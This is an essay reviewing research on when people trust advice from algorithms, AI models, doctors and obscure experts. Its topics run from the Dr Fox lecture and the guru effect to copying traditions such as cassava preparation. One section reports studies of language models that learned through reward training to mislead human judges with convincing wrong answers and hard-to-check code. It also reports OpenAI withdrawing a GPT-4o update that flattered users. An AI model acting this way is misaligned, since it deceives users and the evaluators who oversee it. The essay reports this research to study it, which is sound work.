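The participants in these label experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people preferred the model or were roughly indifferent if they had not seen it perform. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone past results, and 66% of participants chose the model over themselves. When the alternative was another participant, 88% chose the model. So people are often willing to trust an algorithm at first, but they are less willing after seeing it make mistakes or when the alternative is their own judgment.

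People's willingness to take advice also depends on how obvious the adviser's mistakes are. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman's *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* reports four experiments on mistakes that even people with little expertise confidently recognize. These mistakes put participants off more than equally large ones that were harder to spot, whether the adviser was a forecasting model or a language model. Participants avoided another person in much the same way after a blatant mistake.

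This last finding is hard to reconcile with earlier work. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) summarizes previous research as showing that people judge an algorithm's errors more harshly than identical human ones. Part of the difference may be that algorithms make more mistakes that look absurd to people.

Someone who cannot follow an adviser's reasoning has few other signs of its quality, so a blatant mistake deserves attention. How much it should count depends on what else they know. One absurd forecast among hundreds of good ones barely changes the average error. But it may reveal a lasting fault that someone could exploit, as when Go programs failed to detect that a ring of their stones was surrounded.

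People rely on an algorithm more if they can make small adjustments to its advice, according to later work by Dietvorst's team that Fu and Hanaki (2024) review in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*. Allowing such adjustments may therefore keep people from abandoning a good model. The adjustments may make a forecast worse, but a slightly altered good forecast is usually better than one that ignores the model.

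*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines the results of 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favored AI when it seemed more capable than humans and the task did not seem to need personal treatment (d = 0.27). Otherwise they favored humans (d = −0.50). The statistic d is the difference between the average responses to AI and to humans, divided by the standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

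According to MIT Sloan, people tended to prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales and identifying a painting's period. It also notes that coders, not the participants, rated how capable AI seemed and how personal each task was. The analysis therefore shows where people prefer AI, but not that they weigh these two factors themselves. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined experiments on 76,142 consumers and found a small average preference against AI (d = −0.21). They say this resistance depends strongly on context, is changing rapidly and often comes from how researchers study it.

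### Language models as advisers

Most of the older experiments used algorithms that produced a single number. Language models can also argue for their advice and answer questions about it.

Fu and Hanaki asked students to estimate how much of a news article a human, rather than an AI model, had written. The students gave more weight to estimates from ChatGPT and from linguists than to those from other students. Whether they preferred ChatGPT or linguists differed between two rounds of the study. Their estimates improved mainly when they relied on good advice.

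Students don't always recognize good advice. In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) had 118 students answer 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 subjects and gave them advice from a GPT model. The weight students gave the advice did not differ significantly by whether it was labeled "AI chatbot" or "expert", whether it came with a written justification, or whether it was correct. With so few students, the study could have missed small effects, but students who could tell good advice from bad should have given correct advice much more weight.

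Experience with a system can also make people trust it more. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, researchers randomly assigned 658 people to three groups and showed them the same ethical dilemmas. Knowledge at Wharton, apparently describing the same study, reports that 72% of one group said they would not prefer an AI answer. The figure was 53% in a group that knew the source of each answer and had seen its quality, and 46% in a group that did not know the sources. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people trusted an algorithm less after seeing it perform, but their participants had watched it make obvious errors.

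People may also trust an adviser more without acting differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot much more trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.92) and its advice much more convincing (d = 0.91). But donations did not differ significantly between the groups, averaging £25.80 after a conversation with the chatbot, £28.30 after one with a person and £30.40 with no advice.

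The study was too small to show that the chatbot had no effect. Its confidence intervals are consistent with the chatbot lowering donations by about £10 or raising them by about £1, compared with no advice. Participants also had little to defer to, because the chatbot affirmed what the person was already planning in 87% of its conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. When the researchers asked the chatbot to make the donation decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

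People also rated advisers as less manipulative when the advisers agreed with them. Agreement is poor evidence of goodwill, because a manipulative adviser has good reason to agree too.

### Whether people understand human advisers better

One common explanation for distrust of algorithms is that people cannot see how they work. Michael Yeomans and colleagues studied this by comparing computer and human predictions of which jokes someone will find funny, a task that should favor people. The computer did better than strangers, friends and family members. People were still reluctant to rely on it, partly because they thought human recommendations were easier to understand.

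Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues found that people believe they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones, even when they have little insight into either. The researchers suggest that people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that another person does the same, but are less likely to do this with a machine.

Other researchers tested this belief in medicine. They asked people how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm examines scans for skin cancer, had them describe the steps, and then asked again. At first, people felt they understood the doctor better, but the gap narrowed after they tried to explain the process. A patient who rejects an algorithm's diagnosis as too opaque but accepts a doctor's may not understand how either one was reached.

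It can still be rational to prefer a doctor's advice to the system's. A patient can ask a doctor questions and complain if something goes wrong, and may have years of experience of that doctor's advice. These are better reasons for the preference than the feeling of knowing how a doctor thinks.

### Explanations and acceptance

An explanation may make people more willing to accept advice even if it explains nothing. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people waiting to use a photocopier. When the request was for five pages, 60% agreed if the person gave no reason, and 94% agreed if the person said they were in a rush. When the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone using a copier, 93% agreed.

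When the request was to copy 20 pages, 24% of people agreed whether they heard the empty reason or no reason, compared with 42% who heard the real one. People may stop accepting an explanation for its form alone when agreeing would inconvenience them more. Letting someone use a copier is very different from believing a claim, so this experiment can only suggest how people treat advice.

Yifan Ding and colleagues added citations to a chatbot's answers. People trusted the answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, so random citations seem to raise trust mainly among people who don't check them.

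A good explanation can even make people less willing to take good advice. In one experiment, an algorithm always gave students the best possible advice on choosing spare parts. Students who also received an explanation of how it worked followed the advice less often. They may have thought such a simple method couldn't be right, or that they could improve on it.

A useful explanation makes people accept more correct advice and reject more incorrect advice. Judging explanations by how much they raise acceptance is therefore a mistake. If an experiment uses only correct advice, researchers cannot tell a useful explanation from one that just makes people agree.

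### Displayed chains of reasoning

Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Users often see these steps or a summary of them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this display encourages people to defer to the model when they shouldn't.

One argument begins with evidence that the reasoning steps a system displays may not match the process that produced its answer. The steps still read like a person thinking a problem through, so users come to see the system as something that reasons. This alone does not make them defer, since people see children as thinking beings without asking them to calculate a drug dose. But if users also believe that machines are more objective or intelligent than people, they may treat the system as an authority and trust it with tasks without evidence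 that it can do them. For example, a system that detects pneumonia well on chest scans may fail on rarer diseases, although the two tasks look alike to a user.

Lack and colleagues ran no experiment of their own, and they say that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. Much of their evidence is not about displayed reasoning. They cite Ding's experiment to show that random explanations can raise trust, but it tested citations, not chains of reasoning. They also report that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to a source. This suggests that few people check the summaries, but not that displayed reasoning is the cause.

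The most relevant study cited compared several kinds of explanation for diagnosing skin conditions, including some written by language models. Lay people showed more automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong, while experienced primary care doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. This supports a narrower version of the argument, that plausible explanations are risky for people who don't know enough to judge them.

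Other experiments give the argument little support. In Zhang's study, a written justification did not significantly change how much weight students gave the advice. The chatbot in the donation experiment gave reasons for its recommendations far more often than the human advisers did, and people found it more convincing, but their donations barely differed. But neither experiment showed people a model's chain of thought. A direct test would show people the same answers, some of them wrong, with and without the reasoning steps, and count how often they accepted the right answers and the wrong ones.

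Lack and colleagues conclude that AI developers should not ask models to give users reasons for their answers. That seems too strong when users can check the reasons, as the club player could check the grandmaster's winning line. Their advice makes more sense for a patient reading a fluent account of a diagnosis that the patient cannot test.

### Doctors and diagnostic systems

Doctors know much more about medicine than most users of a chatbot, but they still have to decide what to do when a diagnostic system disagrees with them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor is right in 80% of cases and a system in 90%, that their errors are unrelated, and that each case has only two possible diagnoses. The cases then divide as follows:

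| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 72% | 8% |
| Doctor wrong | 18% | 2% |

The doctor and the system disagree in 26% of cases. The final diagnosis is right 90% of the time if the doctor always sides with the system, 80% if the doctor never does, and 85% if the doctor tosses a coin in every disagreement. To do better than always accepting the system's answer, the doctor has to pick the right side in more than 18 of every 26 disagreements, or about 69%. A doctor who always knew when to overrule the system would be right 98% of the time.

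Doctors often fail to benefit from an AI system's advice. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists an AI system's predictions for chest X-rays and found that the predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent opinions, although both were based on the same image.

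Doctors may accept wrong advice as well. Susanne Gaube and colleagues showed physicians chest X-rays with advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist, though humans had written all of it. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label, but wrong advice made diagnoses worse under either label.

Response times show a similar gap between attitudes and choices. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a person but agreed with both equally often.

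Explanations don't reliably help clinicians decide when to overrule a system. According to Lack and colleagues, almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily making them better at telling right advice from wrong. In Maia Jacobs and colleagues' study of antidepressant choices, clinicians chose worse treatments when given a wrong recommendation with a short, easily understood explanation than when given no recommendation.

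Lack and colleagues also describe a study of children's doctors and other clinicians in which many failed to notice that two explanations prioritized opposite features. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, some concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Kasparov gave Deep Blue similar credit when he resigned a drawn position, but the clinicians had more reason for doubt because they could see that the explanation was false.

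When doctors see AI advice may matter more than whether the advice is explained. Fu and Hanaki describe a 2025 study in which physicians did best when they made a diagnosis before seeing the AI advice, and worst when they had no AI advice. Making a diagnosis first gives a doctor something to compare the advice with.

### Whether medicine needs explanations

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors should care more about whether a diagnostic system works than about whether anyone can explain it. Medicine already accepts many treatments on this basis. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still do not fully know why it works. This is justified because careful trials show that lithium helps a particular group of patients under particular conditions. Theories about why a treatment should work are often wrong, so London thinks that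 demanding an explanation may mean preferring a plausible story to better evidence.

A patient can make an informed choice by knowing how often a method is wrong and what the alternatives are. Some ethicists argue that informed consent also requires knowing the steps by which a system reached its conclusion, but this would be a much stricter standard than medicine applies elsewhere. Few patients could describe how their radiologist recognizes a tumor, and the radiologist might not be able to either.

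A better objection is that evidence about a drug carries over to new patients more easily than evidence about a diagnostic system does. A pill contains the same chemical in every hospital, whereas a program's accuracy may depend on a particular brand of scanner or on how one hospital selects its patients, and the developer may change the program with an update. But this is mainly a reason to test systems in each setting and keep testing them, since an explanation of one diagnosis would not show how often the system fails at a new hospital.

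Explanations of how a whole model works can reveal faults before the model harms anyone. Researchers who used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die found that one model treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Patients with asthma had done well in the records because hospitals gave them more intensive care. If hospitals had used the model to decide whom to send home, some of these patients could have died, even though the model accurately predicted the outcomes in the records. The researchers found the problem because they could read the model's rules. A trial might have found it too, but only after exposing patients to the danger.

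Lack and colleagues largely accept London's view of the evidence. They add that doctors need to know which kinds of cases a system is more likely to get wrong, and that researchers can learn this by measuring its performance. They also say that a doctor must combine a system's output with everything else known about the patient. In the invented example above, a doctor could do better this way than by always accepting the system's answer.

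Few diagnostic systems have had the kind of test that London's argument requires. Lack and colleagues cite a 2020 review of studies that compared AI systems with clinicians. It found that a tiny fraction of the studies that claimed AI did better had a suitable design. Many tested a model and a group of doctors on stored images, which can't show what happens when doctors use the model to treat patients.

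One exception is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast cancer screening or to screening in which an AI system helped radiologists read the scans. According to results published in 2025, screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary screening. The rate of false alarms was similar, and the radiologists had 44% fewer scans to read. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the higher detection rate does not prove that the system saves lives. But the trial measured what radiologists and the system achieved together, including the effects of any good advice the radiologists ignored and any bad advice they accepted.

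## Mistaking obscurity for depth

Most of the agents in the earlier cases were competent, even though people could not follow their decisions. But a listener may also fail to follow a speaker because the speaker is talking nonsense. The two experiences can feel alike, and researchers have repeatedly tried to measure how readily people confuse them.

### The Dr Fox lecture

In 1973 Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly published a study in which an actor, Michael Fox, lectured on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". They introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behavior. *The Legendary Dr Fox Lecture* (Improbable Research, 2011) says he prepared the talk the day before from a Scientific American article and deliberately filled it with invented words and contradictions. *Academic Jibberish* (Krashen, 2012) quotes the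 researchers' hypothesis that even experienced educators could be "seduced into feeling satisfied that they have learned".

Fox's lecture lasted an hour, followed by half an hour of discussion. The 55 listeners were social workers, psychologists, psychiatrists, educators and administrators. The first 11 heard him in person at a conference, and two later groups of 11 and 33 watched a recording. *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (Armstrong, 1980) reports that none of them realized the talk was nonsense. According to Significance's *PhDs couldn't tell an actor from a renowned scientist*, everyone at the conference said he had stimulated their thinking, 90% thought he had organized his material well, and 90% thought he had made it interesting.

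Naftulin and colleagues had no control group, so nobody knows how these audiences would have rated a sensible lecture from the same actor, or the same nonsense in a flat voice. Their questionnaire also had no question about whether people had understood the talk. A reader in the online discussion *Footage of the Michael Fox lecture* pointed out that someone could honestly give favorable answers to most of the questions, such as whether Fox seemed interested in his subject, even if the talk made no sense. Some written comments hint at confusion. One listener complained that Fox left out "the last few phrases which I believe would have tied together his ideas". This listener had noticed that the ideas did not connect but still assumed that Fox could have connected them.

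A year later, *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (Ware and Williams, 1974) added some of the missing comparisons. The same actor recorded versions of a lecture on the biochemistry of memory with 26, 14 or 4 substantive points, delivering each in both a lively and a flat manner. Each of 207 students watched one of the six versions, rated it and took a 26-question test.

| Delivery | Points covered | Average rating | Average test score |
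|---|---|---|---|
| Lively | 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 |
| Lively | 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 |
| Lively | 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 26 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| Flat | 14 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| Flat | 4 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was lively, ratings did not differ significantly with the amount of content, although students who heard more content scored higher on the test. With only about 35 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a rating difference of as much as ten points between the lively lectures with the most and least content. Lively delivery had a larger effect, raising ratings of the lecture with the least content by almost 20 points. It also raised test scores, so students had some reason to prefer it. Even the lectures with the least content were understandable, so the experiment tested the effect of charm more than the effect of obscurity.

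Four decades later, Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original recording to new groups of students, who also rated it favorably. According to Education Week (2014), they did so even when the researchers warned them that people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire. But when Peer and Babad asked directly whether they had learned anything, almost all said no, although they had enjoyed the lecture. The question may have made them notice this, and the 1973 audiences, who never had to answer it, may have left still believing they had learned something. If so, people can reduce some of the effect by asking themselves what they learned.

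### Sperber's account of the guru effect

Charm may explain much of Dr Fox's success, but people also admire books they cannot understand. In *The Guru Effect* (2010), the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber tries to explain why readers so often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp".

His account starts from ordinary communication, in which anyone who speaks is asking for attention and so implies that the message is worth the effort to understand. Listeners rely on this when words are unclear, trying different interpretations until they find one that seems worth saying. How long they keep trying depends on how much they respect the speaker. They soon give up on a stranger on a bus who says something incomprehensible, but they expect a famous philosopher who does so to have a good point, and probably an important one, since it takes so much effort to reach.

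Readers who admire a philosopher may search an obscure passage for a meaning that is true and important, and fail to find one. Deciding that the passage is empty would conflict with their opinion of the philosopher, so it is easier to decide that it means more than they can see. They can then believe that it is true and profound without being able to say what it claims. If they do find an interpretation, it will tend to flatter the philosopher, because they have already rejected those that would make the passage false or trivial. Either way, they end up respecting the philosopher more, although they have learned nothing new about the philosopher's ability.

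Admirers then strengthen one another's belief, because each hears the others call the passage profound and takes this as a sign that somebody has understood it. Armstrong suggests that people also admire an unintelligible text because they have spent a long time on it and need to justify the effort. As more people join in, their admiration can grow far beyond what the text deserves.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues, in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have mental mechanisms that protect them from misinformation. They consider whether a source is competent and honest, and whether the message fits what they already know. People cannot compare a passage they do not understand with what they know, so they can judge it only by the author's reputation.

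### When the presumption is reasonable

A student's confusion in a physics lecture is weak evidence that the physics is empty. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of a physicist's difficult passages make sense and 10% do not, and that the student fails to follow 90% of the sensible passages and all of the empty ones. When the student is lost, the chance that the passage makes sense is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.10), or 89%, barely below the original 90%. For a colleague who fails to follow only 10% of the sensible passages and all of the empty ones, the chance drops to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.10), or 47%. Likewise, Kasparov's confusion at a chess move was stronger evidence of a mistake than a club player's would have been.

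The student's confusion is therefore almost no evidence either way, so the student's judgment of the physicist depends almost entirely on where the 90% came from. The figure is well founded if it comes from successful experiments and working machines, but if it comes from having been lost and impressed at earlier lectures, the student's respect for the physicist is circular.

Other people's admiration is evidence that a text is deep only if they would be less likely to admire an empty one. Suppose a reader thinks a book is equally likely to be deep or empty, and that any critic would praise 80% of deep books and 20% of empty ones. Praise from one critic raises the chance that the book is deep to 80%, and praise from a second who judged it independently raises it to 94%. If the second critic is only repeating the first, the chance stays at 80%. If critics would praise anything by this author,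 the chance stays at 50% no matter how many praise the book.

Many academic citations may be this kind of repetition. According to an article in *Significance*, scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists without reading the work. If so, citation counts greatly exaggerate how many people have judged a paper for themselves. The estimate may be too high, because someone can read a paper and still copy its details from another reference list.

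### Experiments on impressive nonsense

Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008) asked people how satisfied they were with explanations of psychological findings. One of these findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A bad explanation of it just repeated that people misjudge what others know. Some versions added that brain scans pointed to a frontal lobe circuit involved in self-knowledge, which didn't help explain the finding.

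The first participants were 81 people without training in neuroscience, according to *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*. On a scale from −3 to +3, adding irrelevant neuroscience raised their average rating of bad explanations from about −0.7 to +0.2, while their rating of good explanations stayed near 0.9. They still preferred good explanations, but by 0.7 points instead of 1.6. The added neuroscience also made explanations more satisfying to 22 students in an introductory neuroscience course. Among 48 experts, it did not improve ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered ratings of good ones.

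Obscurity may not cause this effect. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* reports that in follow-up experiments the effect did not depend on jargon or on the length of the explanation. People may instead think that facts about the brain are more fundamental than facts about behavior. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research showing that people also prefer explanations that give the phenomenon a label, even an empty one.

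The finding that neuroscience language makes explanations more convincing has held up better than a related finding that brain images make scientific claims more convincing. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists two reviews and several other studies that failed to reproduce the effect of images. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes a later study by Weisberg and others that again found the effect of neuroscience language, especially for bad explanations.

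Mathematics can impress people in a similar way. Kimmo Eriksson (2012) showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two real papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology. He added a sentence to one of the abstracts, taken from an unrelated paper and containing an equation that made no sense in the new context. About 62% of those with degrees in the humanities or social sciences thought the paper with the equation was better, compared with 46% of those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. This is what one would expect if people trust mathematics most when they cannot read it, but with 84 people in the first group and 69 in the second, the difference is only just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

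Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2015) studied how people respond to sentences with no intended meaning, using websites that randomly string fashionable words into grammatical sentences such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty." In their first study, 279 students rated ten of these sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The average was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. About 28% of the students gave an average rating above 3, while 18% averaged below 2. Students who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer gave the sentences lower ratings. In later studies, people rated well-known motivational quotations somewhat higher than the random sentences, so most could partly tell the difference.

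Craig Dalton objected that a reader may find real meaning in a random sentence. This is true, but the reader has then supplied the meaning, much as Sperber describes. A more serious limitation is that the sentences had no author, so the experiment shows that people interpret obscure language generously, but not that respect for a guru makes them do so more generously.

Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022) showed 10,195 people in 24 countries meaningless passages attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. When the supposed author was a scientist, 76% of participants gave credibility ratings at or above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 55% when it was a guru. Trusting scientists more usually makes sense, but it does not help when the passage is meaningless.

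Difficult prose alone does not reliably impress people. Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers to make them easier or harder to read without changing their content, and 32 professors rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7. The easy versions averaged about 3.3 and the originals about 4.1. Two of the passages also had a harder version, and the professors rated both slightly below the originals. They seem to have disliked prose that was unusually simple for a journal, but not to have preferred the most difficult prose.

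Daniel Oppenheimer (2006) found that needlessly long words made readers think an author was less intelligent. Readers judged Descartes less intelligent when they read the harder of two translations, even if they knew he was the author, so his reputation did not make difficult prose count in his favor. But readers could understand both translations, whereas the guru effect is about passages that people fail to understand at all.

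### Language models trained on approval

A language model can learn to make wrong answers convincing without anyone intending it. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, this training rewards whatever made those answers convincing.

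Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two small models. One answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve coding problems. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

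Wen and colleagues tried two reward signals for the reading questions. One came from people's judgments of arguments about similar questions, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Judges' error rate before | Judges' error rate after | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
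|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but judges approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, the judges were wrong more than half the time after training. They weren't putting in less effort, as those judging programs spent slightly longer on each program from the trained models and wrote slightly more tests.

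The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated logic. Judges therefore had to rely on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the original model's program. On the reading questions, the trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable, so clear writing can also mislead people.

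The time limits probably account for some of the errors. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), which most people cannot read properly in three minutes. The programming reward was also only a stand-in for human approval. The model earned it by passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues used these because judges in a pilot study had written similar tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

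These models are now several generations old, but larger ones have had related problems. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. The update had done well in trials with users, although some expert testers had felt its behavior was slightly off.

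### Telling real depth from apparent depth

People who cannot follow the content still have to decide whom to believe. Dubourg and colleagues (2025) note broad agreement that the cues people commonly use to tell who is knowledgeable are not very reliable, and that people should use them only when they have nothing better.

One better method is to ask the speaker questions with known answers. Someone in Dr Fox's audience could have asked him to solve an exercise from a game theory textbook without showing him the solution. On ten questions with two possible answers each, a person who is guessing has only about a 1% chance of getting nine or more right. The questions should resemble the ones the listener will later rely on the speaker to answer, and the speaker must not know them in advance.

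Another method is to ask specialists to restate the point in plain words. When colleagues praise a speaker Krashen found incomprehensible, he asks them what the speaker said, and he reports that they can never tell him. Krashen is a critic of academic prose and may remember the cases that suit him, but the question is a good one. The method works better if two specialists answer separately, because they are unlikely to give the same summary of a passage that means nothing. A guru's followers may still give matching answers by repeating the same phrases, so the summary has to be clear enough for an outsider to question.

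Specialists can fail to recognize nonsense outside their own field. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published a deliberately nonsensical article about quantum gravity in the cultural studies journal *Social Text*, whose editors had not asked a physicist to review it. Plain language makes mistakes easier to catch. The linguist Stephen Krashen recalls a conference where the phonetician Peter Ladefoged summarized his findings in ordinary speech and received more criticism than any other speaker Krashen heard. He thought this was because people had understood Ladefoged.

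Predictions can help listeners judge an obscure speaker even when no specialist is available. A circular explanation, like the bad ones in Weisberg's experiments, can fit any result because it only repeats what happened. A useful prediction would probably fail if the speaker knew nothing. Suppose it has an 80% chance of coming true if the speaker understands the subject and a 10% chance otherwise. If it comes true, the odds that the speaker understands go up by a factor of eight. If it fails, they go down by a factor of 4.5. Listeners need to write the prediction down beforehand and agree on what would count as failure, because they can make an obscure statement fit almost any result afterward. Much of philosophy and literary criticism makes no such predictions, so readers mainly have to judge by whether someone can restate the point.

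## Copying what one does not understand

Many useful traditions work for reasons that none of their followers can explain. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich calls such practices causally opaque, meaning that a person cannot easily tell what each step does or how much it matters. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that natural selection favored people who often followed inherited practices on faith, even against their own intuition and experience.

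### Bitter cassava

Henrich's best-known example is cassava, or manioc, a starchy root whose bitter varieties release poisonous cyanide. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon grow mainly these varieties, although safer ones are available. Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why "Bitter" Cassava?*, began from the assumption that this is partly because the bitter plants yield more. Preparing them takes several days:

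1. Women scrape and grate the roots, which breaks open the plant's cells and starts to release the cyanide.
2. They wash and squeeze the pulp, separating it into liquid, starch and fiber. The water releases more of the poison and squeezing rinses it away, as The Conversation explains.
3. They boil the liquid, which they can then drink.
4. They leave the starch and fiber to sit for about two days.
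5. They bake the starch and fiber into bread.

Darna Dufour and colleagues measured the cyanide at each stage and found that it kept falling until almost none was left. A cook could not discover this alone, because her only warnings are a bitter taste and immediate sickness. A shorter process removes both but leaves enough cyanide to cause harm over many years. Because the full method works, she has probably never seen anyone with chronic poisoning. Even if she had, she would struggle to connect a swollen neck or damaged nerves with bread eaten years before.

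Henrich imagines a self-reliant mother who drops the steps that seem unnecessary when preparing bitter manioc (quoted in New Liturgical Movement, 2021). Her quicker method removes the bitterness and gives her more time for her children, but years or decades later her family develops chronic cyanide poisoning.

This is a thought experiment, but people in parts of Africa that depend on cassava do suffer from cyanide poisoning, with epidemics especially where the crop is new. The physician Hans Rosling investigated an outbreak of paralysis in 1981. Poor farmers had sold all their processed cassava at a record price, come home hungry and eaten roots straight from the field. They had always known that cassava needed three days of processing, but none had ever heard of anyone being poisoned. The outbreak shows what can happen when people skip the whole process, but Henrich's argument depends on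 the last steps, whose benefits are much harder to notice.

Keeping a step without knowing what it does can be sensible. If leaving out a necessary step would do 50 times as much harm as the trouble of performing it, a learner should keep any step with more than a 2% chance of being necessary. The case for keeping it is weaker if the learner can safely leave it out once and see what happens, which the cassava cook cannot do.

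Copying can also preserve steps that never worked. Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, in *'Over-imitation'*, describe the cargo cults of Melanesia, whose members had seen goods arrive for European colonists but not how they were made. They built wooden planes and radio stations and drilled with wooden bayonets, hoping their ancestors would send them goods too. Unlike the Tukanoan method, which has long kept people healthy, the things the cults copied had only accompanied the arrival of goods.

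The cassava cooks may also have their own reason for the puzzling step. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, asked Dufour whether leaving the starch and fiber to sit affected the taste. She replied that it gives the bread a sourdough flavor and a texture the Tukanoans prefer, and that people often commented on how well a woman made bread. She also said this step takes time but little effort. The hard work comes earlier, when the cook can taste the improvement.

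If this is right, a cook can keep the step because she likes the result, without taking anything on faith. Mercier and Morin acknowledge that the Tukanoans may like the flavor only because they grew up with it, and suggest testing whether people from other cultures prefer the same bread. Either way, the cook doesn't know that the delay removes cyanide. The example is therefore good evidence that a tradition can solve a problem its followers don't understand, but weaker evidence that people follow traditions blindly.

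### The transparent box

In an experiment, researchers can make sure that a step is useless and that the learner can see this. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) describes an experiment with two boxes, identical except that one was opaque and the other clear. A demonstrator pulled a bolt from the top of the box, pushed a stick into the hole beneath it, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out a reward. The actions at the top did nothing, because a barrier inside stopped the stick, and this was visible in the clear box.

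The participants were 12 chimpanzees aged two to six at a sanctuary in Uganda, and 16 children aged 41 to 59 months at nurseries in Scotland. Each had three tries with each box, and half of each group started with the opaque one. Horner and Whiten calculated the share of stick insertions, across both holes, that went into the useless top one. The table gives the median for each group.

| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
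|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless actions when the box was opaque and mostly stopped when it was clear. Those that started with the clear box largely ignored the top of the opaque one as well, so they seem to have remembered what they had learned. In separate tests, most chose a rake that could reach food over one that could not, so they probably understood that the stick had to touch the reward.

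The children used the top hole just as much when they could see that it was useless. In a pilot study, other children had told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her. In the main experiment she therefore told each child to do whatever they thought necessary to get the reward, a sticker, and left the room, but the children still copied her.

Each row of the table covers only six chimpanzees or eight children, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the species is large. Its cause is harder to establish because the demonstrator was always human, which means only the children were watching a member of their own species.

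### Telling children to skip the useless steps

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) named this behavior in *The hidden structure of overimitation*. Overimitation means copying demonstrated steps that visibly do not contribute to the result. By this definition, the children overimitated only with the clear box, because they could not tell which actions mattered on the opaque one.

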